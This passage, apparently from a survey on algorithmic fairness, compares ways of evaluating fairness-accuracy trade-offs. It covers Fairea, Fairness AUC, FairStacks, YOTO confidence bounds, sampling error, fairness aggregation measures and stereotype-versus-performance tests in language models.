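Chen and colleagues then ran a larger study of 17 methods, some of which are the same algorithm with a different target. Each of their eight tasks pairs one of five datasets with one protected attribute, such as predicting high income while protecting sex. They applied the methods to seven kinds of model and ran each combination of task, model and method 50 times. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations. Averaged over 11 performance measures, the share with a significant drop was 53%. Fairness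 improved significantly in only 46% of combinations, averaged over four measures, and 25% of individual runs were in the lose-lose region.

Reweighting, which gives each training example a weight based on its group and label, produced a good or win-win result in 77% of runs, the highest share of any method, but came first in only 13% of the comparisons. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then optimises for performance and fairness together, came first most often, in 30%. Reweighting is probably the better choice for someone who can try only one method, but Fairway is worth including if there is time to test several.

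The ranking rule is also debatable. Chen and colleagues rank every win-win result above every good one and use the area only to rank the good results against each other. In the example, a model with an accuracy of 0.821 and a fairness of 0.851 would outrank one with 0.819 and 0.99, although hardly anyone would choose the first model.

The methods also did worse on datasets with unequal classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that classification is harder on these datasets, but the baseline may also partly explain the result. In the Bank dataset, which is used to predict who will open a deposit account, 87.3% of people are in the larger class. A model with 90% accuracy can lose only 2.7 points before always predicting the larger class beats it on both accuracy and fairness. A method that lowers accuracy by four points would therefore fail on this dataset but might easily pass on one with balanced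 classes.

Methods that targeted one fairness measure often did poorly on another. Reject option classification changes the model's most uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, and one version of it targets equal acceptance rates. This version worsened both accuracy and fairness in 1.3% of runs when Chen and colleagues measured fairness by acceptance rates, but in 22.6% when they measured it by the average difference between groups in true and false positive rates.

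The baseline doesn't work for some fairness measures. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has error rates that differ by 20 percentage points between men and women. Discarding predictions can therefore make this gap larger. Chen and colleagues had to leave the error-rate gap out of their Fairea analysis, which reduced the number of pairs of measures from 20 to 15.

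*Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) proposes automated tuning to repair unfair models. It also sorts existing methods into Fairea's regions and finds that most have a poor trade-off.

### Fairness AUC: an area for a set of models

Little and colleagues don't ask whether one model beats a baseline. They take any finite set of trained models, which could be one method at 20 settings or several unrelated methods, and add a constant model as the perfectly fair end. For each level of fairness $f$, their curve gives the best accuracy among the models that are at least that fair:

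$$\text{TAF}(f) = \max\{\text{Acc}(h) : \text{Fair}(h) \ge f\}$$

TAF stands for trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The curve is a staircase, and compared with the performance-fairness curves in the previous section, the axes are swapped. Fairness AUC is its weighted average height:

$$\text{FAUC} = \frac{\int_0^1 \text{TAF}(f)\,w(f)\,df}{\int_0^1 w(f)\,df}$$

The weight $w(f)$ expresses how much the user cares about accuracy at each level of fairness. With equal weights throughout, the two-class example scores 0.8125, but 86% of that comes from fairness levels below 0.85, where there are no models and the curve simply continues at A's accuracy. Little and colleagues therefore give zero weight to fairness below 0.80 in their experiments and equal weight above it. The score becomes

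$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \times 0.81 + 0.10 \times 0.75}{0.20} = 0.7825$$

The constant model alone would score 0.75, and adding model A raises this to 0.7675. Debiasing contributes only the last 0.015, all from model B. Allowing random mixtures of models, as in the previous section, would raise the total to about 0.799.

Little and colleagues take their 0.80 cutoff from the threshold that US employment regulators use for disparate impact. Han and colleagues note that the regulators' rule concerns a ratio, in which the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Little and colleagues instead define fairness as 1 minus the difference in rates. A model that gave 31% of men and 11% of women the favourable answer, matching the true rates in Adult, would have a fairness of exactly 0.80 by their definition but a ratio of 0.35, far below the regulators' threshold.

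They also prove that, under certain assumptions, some set of weights reproduces any user's ranking of the curves. One assumption is that the value of extra accuracy at one level of fairness doesn't depend on the accuracy available at another. This often fails for a user who will deploy only one model. Suppose a user picks the model with the highest sum of accuracy and fairness, and the two options, written as (accuracy, fairness), are (0.80, 0.85) and (0.70, 0.95). Both sum to 1.65, so raising the accuracy of the less fair model to 0.84 makes the user better off. But if the fairer model had an accuracy of 0.75, its sum would be 1.70, and the same improvement wouldn't help. A fixed weight can't be positive in the first case and zero in the second, so the theorem doesn't cover this user.

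### Stacking models to raise the frontier

The set of models doesn't have to stay as it is. Little and colleagues propose FairStacks, which combines the models' scores into a weighted sum and chooses the weights $w_i$ to minimise prediction error under a limit on bias:

$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{j} L\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i(x_j),\, y_j\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big|\sum_i w_i\, b_i\Big| \le \tau$$

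Here $h_i(x_j)$ is model $i$'s score for person $j$, $y_j$ the correct label, $L$ the prediction error, and $b_i$ the difference between the two groups' average scores under model $i$. The limit $\tau$ is the trade-off hyperparameter. If one model favours men and another favours women, their biases can cancel in the sum while both still contribute to accuracy. Giving one model a weight of 1 and the rest 0 reproduces that model, so the best combination should never be worse than any of the original models, at least on the data used to fit the weights.

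The constraint applies to average scores, so decisions can still differ between groups. Little and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.4 and half scores 0.8. Both averages are 0.6, so the score bias is zero. With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone in the first group gets the favourable decision, but only half of the second group does. Little and colleagues argue that such cases are unlikely when the models' scores vary in similar ways in both groups, and report seeing them only in examples built for the purpose.

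They tested FairStacks on five datasets, using half of each for training the models, a quarter for fitting the stacking weights and a quarter for testing. The table shows Fairness AUC for three of the tasks, averaged over ten splits.

| Method | Adult (gender) | Adult (race) | Bank (age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.772 | 0.830 | 0.920 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.883 |
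| Fair boosted trees | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Repeated reweighting or relabelling | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| FairStacks, random forest trees | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.942 |
| FairStacks, all models | 0.866 | 0.899 | 0.947 |

The fairest test of stacking compares the random forest with FairStacks applied to the trees of a random forest, because both use the same kind of model. On Adult with gender as the protected attribute, the score rises from 0.772 to 0.843 with FairStacks. The last row is harder to interpret because it combines every method in the study. Adding models to a set can never lower its curve, which gives this row an advantage over any single method with 20 settings.

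In the copies of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used, always predicting the more common class gives an accuracy of 75.2% on Adult and 87.3% on Bank, and the Fairness AUC would equal the accuracy. The random forest's 0.772 on Adult is thus only about two points better than this baseline. On Bank, fair boosted trees beat the baseline by less than half a point, although the two studies' copies of the data differ somewhat.

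The results on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, look odd when race is the protected attribute, so the results on Adult are safer evidence. The random forest scores 0.524 on COMPAS, but giving the same answer every time is right 54.5% of the time in Chen and colleagues' copy of the dataset, and scores should not fall below that. FairStacks with all models scores 0.796, which is remarkably high for a dataset on which models are usually right about two-thirds of the time.

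### One model's gain or a whole set

In the two-class example, models C, D and E don't affect Fairness AUC because they lie below the frontier, but under Fairea they count as three failures out of four. If a user can train many models and pick one on held-out data, the failures only waste computing time. The failure rate is more useful for a user who applies a method once with a fixed setting.

Fairea's idea also applies to text classifiers, including those Han and colleagues trained on BIOS. The table compares the test scores of some of their selected models with the line from the undebiased model (82% accuracy, 58% fairness) to a model that always answers "professor" (30% accuracy, 100% fairness).

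| Model | Selection rule | Accuracy | Fairness | Baseline fairness | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Smallest DTO | 81.4 | 62.4 | 58.5 | 3.9 |
| ADV | Smallest DTO | 64.6 | 83.7 | 72.0 | 11.7 |
| DADV | Smallest DTO | 68.1 | 79.5 | 69.2 | 10.3 |
| A-ADV | Smallest DTO | 69.7 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 10.9 |
| DADV | Best fairness | 61.8 | 88.6 | 74.3 | 14.3 |
| INLP | P@F+5% | 53.8 | 75.0 | 80.7 | −5.7 |

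The INLP model in the last row, which random relabelling beat in the previous section, is in the poor region. Among the models with the smallest DTO, ADV has the largest lead over the baseline, but A-ADV ranks first by DTO. These leads differ by less than 1.5 points, and fairness varies by several points between training runs for DADV and A-ADV, so the order means little. DADV's fairest model has the largest lead in the table, but it loses 20 points of accuracy, which few users would accept.

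Comparing individual models with the line doesn't depend on the integration limits, which Han and colleagues don't state. The earlier comparison of this line's area with the published areas does depend on them.

A model that writes text has no majority class to use as a baseline, but on StereoSet, random choices among the fillers can serve the same purpose. Choosing entirely at random gives an LM and an SS of 50. On religion, Liang and colleagues' 30-epoch version of INLP has an SS of 55.91 and an LM of 82.83. Replacing about 26% of the original GPT-2's choices with random ones would give the same SS and an LM of 78.3. INLP's LM is 4.5 points above this baseline, although its ICAT is lower than the original model's. Random replacement lowers LM by about 4.8 points for each point it takes off SS, more than twice the loss that would leave ICAT unchanged, so beating it is a weak test on this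 benchmark.

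## How far sampling error can move a curve

A different test set would give every model slightly different accuracy and fairness scores. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) demonstrate this in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, using the COMPAS dataset on reoffending. They trained one model, split 2,000 held-out defendants at random into two subsets, and plotted the model's trade-off curve on each. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve has a larger gap between groups than the other. Someone who mistook the curves for those of two debiasing methods would call one method worse.

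### The best attainable curve

Taufiq and colleagues plot the gap itself, so lower is better. Writing $\Phi(h)$ for the gap of a model $h$, they define the optimal curve as the smallest gap attainable at each accuracy $\psi$:

$$\tau^{*}(\psi) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Phi(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(h) \ge \psi$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, such as neural networks of a given design. Both quantities refer to the whole population, so nobody can compute this curve from a finite dataset. The aim is to find an upper and a lower limit for it. A debiasing method with points above the upper limit is probably doing worse than it could. If its points lie between the limits, an apparent weakness may just be sampling error.

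### One training run for the whole curve

Instead of training a separate model for each value of $\lambda$, Taufiq and colleagues adapt a technique called You Only Train Once, or YOTO, in which $\lambda$ is an extra input to a single network. The network minimises an average over many values of $\lambda$:

$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\, L(h(\cdot,\lambda)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{fair}}(h(\cdot,\lambda)) \,\big]$$

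$L$ is the prediction error, and $L_{\text{fair}}$ is a smooth version of the gap, computed from the model's scores because yes-or-no decisions provide no gradient for training. Training draws a new $\lambda$ for each batch, between 0.000001 and 10 on a logarithmic scale. Small side networks turn $\lambda$ into a multiplier and an offset for each number in a chosen layer, so the same weights can behave like a lightly or a heavily debiased model. After training, setting $\lambda$ selects the corresponding classifier.

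In theory, a single network that is large enough does as well at every $\lambda$ as a model trained for that value alone, but it is hard to know whether a real network is large enough. The single network gives a smooth curve, whereas separately trained models give scattered points, especially at high accuracy. This smoothness can mislead because all the points share one training run, so an unlucky run can shift the whole curve without leaving a visible bump.

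### Intervals from held-out data

The next step uses a calibration set, which is held-out data that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a model's true accuracy lies within $\delta$ of its accuracy on $n$ independent examples, where

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\alpha)$ is 3.69. With 1,000 examples, $\delta$ is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, and with 10,000 it is 0.014. If measured accuracy is 80%, the interval is therefore 75.7% to 84.3% with 1,000 examples and 78.6% to 81.4% with 10,000. The bound holds for any classifier, so it is conservative. The normal approximation gives a narrower interval, 2.5 points either way with 1,000 examples, but its guarantee is only approximate.

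A fairness gap is harder to estimate precisely because it is a difference between two rates, each measured on only part of the data. Taufiq and colleagues describe two ways to build a confidence interval for it. One computes a separate interval for each group's rate and adds the widths. The other pairs each member of the smaller group with a randomly chosen member of the larger one, averages the differences, and discards the unpaired members. The table shows the results of both methods for 1,000 people, using Hoeffding's inequality, along with the normal approximation for groups with true rates of 80%. Each entry is the distance, in percentage points, from the estimate to either end of a 95% interval.

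| Calculation | Groups of 500 and 500 | Groups of 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, added | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Pairs | 12.1 | 27.2 |
| Normal approximation | 5.0 | 8.3 |

The smaller group has the most influence on the result in every row. Pairing is slightly better for equal groups and much worse for unequal ones, where it discards 800 people.

Equal opportunity is measured only on true members of a class, so the samples can be even smaller. The test set of the four-group version of BIOS should have around 20 female surgeons from less wealthy countries. If a model's true recognition rate for such surgeons is 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 points. Even if the comparison group is very large, a gap would have to reach about 22 points to be distinguishable from chance.

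*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing one estimated gap with a fixed threshold, because this ignores group size. For large groups, the paper uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. For small groups, it uses Bayesian intervals, which are wider when the group has fewer people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the same framework to define the smallest detectable gap for a group of a given size. If the gap is smaller than that, a test that finds no bias is not evidence of fairness.

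### Why the lower limit needs an extra assumption

An upper limit on the optimal curve is easy to find, because the gap of any trained model is attainable. Suppose the calibration data show, with 97.5% confidence each, that a model's accuracy is at least 0.80 and that its gap is at most 0.06. Then with 95% confidence, the best attainable gap at an accuracy of 0.80 is at most 0.06. This holds even if the model is badly trained, although the limit will then be loose.

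No such argument works for the lower limit. If the model's gap is at least 0.03, a better model might still have a gap of 0.01 at the same accuracy. One has to subtract the amount by which the model falls short of the best:

$$\Delta(h) = \Phi(h) - \tau^{*}(\text{acc}(h))$$

This amount is unknown because it depends on the curve one is trying to find. Taufiq and colleagues estimate it by training a few ordinary models, usually two, at random values of $\lambda$. They take $\Delta$ to be the largest margin by which any of these models beats the YOTO curve, or zero if none does. They also prove that $\Delta$ shrinks as the training set grows, but only for a model that minimises the training gap at its required accuracy, which ordinary training may not find.

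The adjustment worked well on Adult. With equalized odds as the fairness measure, 54% of the separately trained models initially beat the supposed lower limit, and none did after the adjustment. On COMPAS with the same measure, the reported figure is 80%, and five extra models didn't change it. This is strange, because Taufiq and colleagues say that YOTO did better than most other methods there. Either the table contains an error or the lower limit was wrong, so the upper limit is safer to rely on.

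The 95% guarantee also applies to each point on the curve separately. The simplest way to cover 40 points at once is to divide $\alpha$ by 40, which widens the accuracy interval for 1,000 examples from ±4.3 to ±6.1 percentage points.

### Results on online comments

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets, a set of celebrity photographs, and the Jigsaw collection of online comments. From Jigsaw they kept the 107,106 comments that refer to men or to women but not both. The task was to detect toxic comments, which were grouped by the gender they mention, regardless of who wrote them. Their model was BERT, and $\lambda$ adjusted its summary of each comment just before the final layer. They used 10% of the data, or about 10,700 comments, for calibration.

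Taufiq and colleagues then compared six other methods with the limits. They class points above the upper limit as suboptimal, and the table gives the share of each method's points in that group. The limits here use Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account and is often tighter than Hoeffding's.

| Method | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
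| Adversarial training | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 60% | 71% | 60% |
| Randomised thresholds | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| Linear penalty | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| YOTO's penalty, trained separately | 12% | 53% | 13% |
| Kernel density penalty | 8% | 17% | 25% |

Each of the four penalty methods adds a different smooth version of the gap to the training loss. Randomised thresholds adjust a classifier's decisions after training. Adversarial training does very badly on demographic parity but has no suboptimal points on the other two measures, so a judgement based on one measure would not hold for the others. For equal opportunity, YOTO clearly outperformed separate models trained with the same penalty. But 14% of the linear-penalty points and 6% of the adversarial ones fall below the lower limit on that measure, which is further evidence that the limit can be too high.

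These shares don't account for the sampling error in each method's measured point, which has sampling error too. In a second analysis, Taufiq and colleagues used the highest plausible accuracy and the lowest plausible gap for every point. Across all the datasets, the share of adversarial training points judged suboptimal fell from 45% to 20%, and the share for randomised thresholds fell from 35% to 23%. Sampling error could therefore explain more than half of the adversarial training points first judged suboptimal.

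One YOTO run on Jigsaw took about 320 minutes, while training 40 separate models at 310 minutes each would take more than 200 hours, or 39 times as long. Randomised thresholds would take only about five times as long as YOTO, because they need one trained classifier plus half an hour for each setting. The time saving would be even smaller for INLP, which needs only one sequence of projections.

### How limited training data tilt the result

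Calibration intervals describe uncertainty about a finished model, but a limited training set makes the model itself miss the point on the frontier that its designer wanted. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025, revised 2026) analyse this problem in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* for linear regression with two groups and one shared model. They measure accuracy by the squared error in each group and fairness by the difference between the two errors. The designer chooses a weight $w$ for the first group's error and $1-w$ for the second's, and varying $w$ traces the frontier.

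Sampling error can change the difference between two groups' errors much more than it changes their average. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has one coefficient $\beta$, whose ideal value is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Apart from unavoidable noise, the groups' errors are $(\beta-1)^2$ and $\beta^2$. With equal weights, the average error is lowest at $\beta = 0.5$, where both errors are 0.25. If the training data happen to give 0.6 instead, the first group's error falls to 0.16 and the second's rises to 0.36. The average rises by only 0.01, but the difference between the groups grows from 0 to 0.20.

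Fallah and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The weighted error grows with the square of the estimation mistake, because the target model minimizes that error. The target model usually doesn't minimize either group's own error, so each group's error changes roughly in proportion to the mistake. A mistake half as large, giving a coefficient of 0.55, would raise the average error by a quarter as much but still leave a difference of 0.10 between the groups. The mistake can never lower both groups' errors. Under some further assumptions, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower error when the samples are large.

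The designer can reduce the loss by choosing whom to sample. If the distribution of people's features is already known, for instance from administrative records, the best allocation is roughly

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{w\,\sigma_1}{(1-w)\,\sigma_2}\sqrt{\frac{s_1}{s_2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in a group's outcomes and $s$ measures how widely its features vary, adjusted for their relevance to the shared model. With equal noise and spread, a weight of 0.6 calls for 60% of the sample. If the feature distributions are unknown, there is a further error that grows with the squared distance between the groups' ideal models. Equal samples keep that error smallest, so the more the groups differ, the more even the split should be. In simulations, the best share did move towards one half as the groups became more different. Equal samples don't guarantee equal harm, however. In another simulation,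 with 30 people from each group, the group with more varied features suffered the larger increase in error.

Fallah and colleagues also bound the damage along the whole frontier at once. With high probability, the distance between the two groups' errors under the fitted model and under the target model is, for every weight $w$, at most

$$C \sum_{g} \left( \sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}} + \frac{d+\ln(8/\delta)}{n_g} \right)$$

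Here $d$ is the number of features, $n_g$ is the sample size of group $g$, and $\delta$ sets the chance that the bound fails. In large samples, halving the bound takes about four times as much data from both groups, and collecting more from the larger group alone soon stops helping. The bound still holds if the designer looks at the fitted models before choosing $w$. But the constant $C$ depends on unknown properties of the population, so the formula shows how fast the error shrinks but can't give an interval for a particular dataset. The bound also applies to the fitted models' true errors, so it doesn't correct the optimistic bias from picking a point by its test score.

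They extend the analysis to logistic regression and find the same kinds of error. The proofs don't cover BERT, but the basic reason for the tilt is that the best compromise is rarely the best model for either group, which should also be true of BERT.

### An interval for the difference between two areas

One can use the bootstrap to compare two methods by area, treating the test set as a stand-in for the population. One draws people from the test set with replacement until there are as many as before, recomputes both curves and their areas, and records the difference between the areas. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate interval. This requires only the stored predictions and no new training.

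Each resample must use the same people for both methods. A sample with unusually easy biographies raises both areas, so the effect largely cancels in the difference. Suppose each area has a standard error of 1 point and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then √(1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.63 points, whereas treating the areas as independent would give 1.41. Two methods can therefore have overlapping intervals and still differ clearly.

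The range over which the area is computed and the settings on each frontier should stay the same in every resample. This is easy if the settings were chosen on validation data, as in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*. Removing dominated models again in each resample would inflate the curves, because it would favor models that scored well by chance.

In a plain bootstrap, a cell with two people is empty in about 13% of resamples. Its rate is then undefined, which is the problem that probably distorted the BIOS development scores. Resampling within each combination of profession and group prevents empty cells. But if a model recognises both people in a cell, the cell's rate will still be 100% in every resample, so the interval won't reflect any uncertainty about that rate.

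Resampling also inflates gaps. Suppose two groups have the same true rate and the measured difference between them has a standard error of 5 points. The measured gap, which is the absolute difference, will average about 4 points, and the gap in a resample will average about 5.6 because resampling adds more noise. An interval for a single curve can therefore be too low on the fairness axis. The problem is smaller for the difference between two methods with similar gaps.

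Resampling on StereoSet should draw target terms rather than individual items, because items about the same term are related. The development set has only about three religion terms, and three terms allow only ten distinct resamples, too few for a useful confidence interval.

Random seeds are a separate source of error. Averaging over them does nothing about an unrepresentative test set, and a huge test set can't reveal whether one training run was lucky. Suppose the difference in area has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, and a standard error of 0.6 from the choice of test examples. With five seeds, the combined standard error is

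$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{5} + 0.6^2} = 0.90$$

Reporting the two parts separately is useful because they call for different remedies. Here, another five seeds would reduce the error to 0.76, while doubling the test set would reduce it only to 0.79. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread between seeds, so the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

### Whether 44.5 is better than 44.0

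Han and colleagues give no interval for the areas of DADV (44.5) and A-ADV (44.0), but their other results allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. The A-ADV model with the smallest DTO has a fairness of 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. If the 78.8% is an average of five runs, as for most methods in fairlib, its standard error is 3.4 points. In the rebuilt curve, this model is at one end of a straight line that spans 32 points of accuracy. Raising its fairness by 3.4 points would add about 0.55 to A-ADV's area, enough to put it above DADV's.

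One standard error in the fairness of DADV's fairest model also moves DADV's area by about 0.32. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard error is 0.64. The lead of 0.5 then has a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 1.8, not counting error in any other model or in the test set.

The comparison also depends on which people are in the data. Under the F@P-10% rule, the selected DADV and A-ADV models both have 64.2% fairness on the development data, but DADV leads by 1.6 points on the test data. Under P@F+10%, A-ADV's lead grows from 0.2 points on the development data to 1.8 on the test data. Changes of this size are enough to obscure the difference in area, which averages only about one point of fairness.

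The difference between the two areas is therefore not a good reason to prefer DADV to A-ADV. DADV's lead of 4.7 over INLP is much more likely to be real, although INLP was run only once, so its variation between seeds is unknown.

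## When the fairness measure or the test labels change

Changing how researchers combine the groups' results into one fairness score, or which labels they treat as correct, can reverse a ranking of the same models. More test data would narrow the interval around DADV's lead over A-ADV, but it would not remove the effect of these choices.

### One training run, several fairness scores

Han and colleagues open *Fair Enough* with the two undebiased BIOS models described earlier, taken from two epochs (passes through the data) of a single training run. The models hardly differ for professors, but for paralegals the model with smaller gaps also recognises fewer people. Which model is fairer depends on how one combines these results.

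Here are invented true positive rates for paralegals with the same kind of conflict.

| Model | Women, wealthy country | Women, other country | Men, wealthy country | Men, other country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Model P treats three groups alike and one much worse. Model Q is worse for everybody, but every group lies 0.10 from the average. Six common measures give these results:

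| Measure | P | Q | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap from the average | 0.075 | 0.100 | P |
| Largest gap from the average | 0.150 | 0.100 | Q |
| Worst-group score | 0.60 | 0.45 | P |
| Highest rate minus lowest | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| Lowest rate divided by average | 0.80 | 0.82 | Q |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.75 | 0.69 | P |

With the 80% threshold from US employment rules, both models pass on the first ratio and fail on the second.

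Han and colleagues point out that many of these measures belong to one family, the generalised mean:

$$M_p(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here the $v_i$ are the gaps. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary mean, 2 gives the root mean square, and very large values approach the largest gap. Q scores 0.10 for every $p$. P scores 0.075 at $p=1$, 0.087 at $p=2$ and 0.107 at $p=4$, so the ranking reverses near $p=3.2$. Choosing $p$ means judging how much worse one large gap is than several small ones, which no experiment can settle.

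Some researchers also weight groups by size. Men from less wealthy countries make up about 3% of the paralegals in the BIOS training data. With weights like these, P's mean gap falls from 0.075 to 0.012, because the group it disadvantages gets very little weight.

A seemingly harmless change to the fairness measure can also reverse a ranking on the real data. In their BIOS experiments, Han and colleagues add up the four groups' gaps, whereas the "mean gap" in their list of measures divides that sum by the number of groups. Dividing by four would raise the undebiased model's fairness from 58% to 89.5%, and DTO would then depend mostly on accuracy. Among the models they list for each method, the smallest DTO would be 20.8 for INLP, 21.1 for ADV, 21.2 for DADV and 21.4 for A-ADV. This reverses the published order under the smallest-DTO rule, although the differences are tiny. The undebiased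 model would also score 20.8, so no method would clearly beat it. Ranking the methods by area over a fixed accuracy range would give the same order as before, because dividing by four shrinks every gap by the same factor.

Putting a worst-group score on the fairness axis would change the curves. A model that predicts "professor" for everyone is at the perfectly fair end of a BIOS curve, but its worst-group score averages 0.036 over the 28 professions. The left end of the curve would therefore drop almost to zero, and replacing randomly chosen predictions with "professor" would lower the fairness score instead of raising it.

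Han and colleagues recommend the worst-group score when the main concern is how well the model serves the worst-off group. For equality between groups they recommend gaps, which are on the same scale as the rates themselves, or ratios if relative differences matter more. They ask researchers to report:

- the statistics of the dataset, such as the number of people from each group in each class
- the rate or other metric compared across groups
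- whether the calculation uses scores, gaps or ratios
- how it combines the groups, and why
- how it combines the classes, and why

The checklist covers only the fairness score, so a full report would also need the selection rule and the treatment of empty cells.

The two BIOS models show that a fairness ranking needs a stated aggregation rule. Neither model is debiased, so they can't show how much performance is lost through debiasing. But they do suggest that comparisons between a debiased model and its baseline should account for when training stopped, since stopping at different epochs can cause part of the difference in fairness.

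### Stereotypes and unequal performance

The measures above compare how well a model recognises members of different groups, but the GPT-2 curves had a stereotype test on the fairness axis. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that association bias and empirical fairness can be independent, although researchers often assume that reducing stereotypes will also make performance more equal. Association bias is a systematic difference in how a model represents words for different groups, such as a closer link from "doctor" to "man" than to "woman". Empirical fairness is equal performance for the groups of people who use the model.

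Their thought experiment has four groups, named after the points of the compass. Southerners use the word "northern" negatively, so a sentiment classifier trained on everyone's words links it with negative sentiment. Removing that link doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, but it takes away a clue to what southerners mean. "Northern" makes up a quarter of southerners' words, so if the classifier had to guess among its three labels whenever it saw the word, its accuracy on southerners' words would fall from 100% to 83%.

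Debiasing a group's name thus improves performance for that group only if its members use the name more often or differently than other people do. Cabello and colleagues cite several studies that found other people use such names more often. Democrats on Twitter, for example, mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, because members of the group use them differently.

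They then tested 13 language models, all BERT or similar designs. They used three association measures to compare how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. One, LPBS, uses the probabilities of the two pronouns in simple sentences about an occupation. The other two, WEAT-L and WEAT-T, are versions of the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures how close words are in the model's representation. To measure empirical fairness, they used sentences in which men and women had filled in a missing word. They compared how often the model's top prediction matched each group's answer, and how high the model ranked that answer.

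The table lists the five models that score best on at least one measure, with the best scores in bold. Lower scores are better, and the scores don't show which gender a bias favours.

| Model | LPBS | WEAT-L | WEAT-T | First-guess gap | Ranking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | **0.18** | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.63 | **0.24** | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.98 | 0.36 | **0.12** | 0.89 | 0.54 |
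| BERT-large, cased | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | **0.07** | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 | **0.06** |

Each of the five measures gives a different winner. Even the association measures give conflicting results, with ALBERT-base leaning strongly towards women by LPBS and towards men by WEAT-L.

Cabello and colleagues report only the signs of the correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate the sizes. Of the six pairings of an association measure with a performance gap, five have correlations between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between WEAT-L and the ranking gap, is 0.61, which is too high to call the two properties uncorrelated. With only 13 models, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.55 in either direction. The first-guess gaps are all below 1.7 points, so noise could hide a real relationship. The thought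 experiment proves that the two properties can be independent, but the data support only the weaker claim that association scores are a poor guide to performance gaps.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) had made a related comparison in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, but they defined groups by whom a text mentions or targets, not by who uses the model. They made word vectors more or less biased, then used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT and the systems' gaps. The clearest link was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task with word2vec vectors.

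In experiments on English hate speech detection, WEAT, a stereotype score, correlated positively with the gap in true positive rates when debiasing adjusted the finished word vectors, but negatively when it rebalanced the training text. This matters for comparing debiasing methods, because the same improvement in WEAT can go with a smaller gap under one method and a larger gap under another.

Poorly matched tests explain part of the disagreement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests and found moderate to high correlations on the pronoun task, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier work disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the internal and application measures used different datasets.

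*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) applied one measure both to a model's raw next-word probabilities and to its answers when prompted with a pronoun task. For gender, the correlation between the two across occupations was at least 0.94 within each of the four models, so each model leaned towards men or women for much the same jobs in both settings. But the size of the bias can still change a lot. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22.0% in the raw probabilities and 9.9% in the prompted answers.

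Changing a model's stereotypes and measuring the effect gives better evidence than a correlation. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three large language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then used the models to make predictions about people's credit, employment and income. Those predictions became fairer in most settings, without a significant loss of performance. Reducing a model's stereotypes can therefore make its applications fairer, even if a stereotype score doesn't predict by how much.

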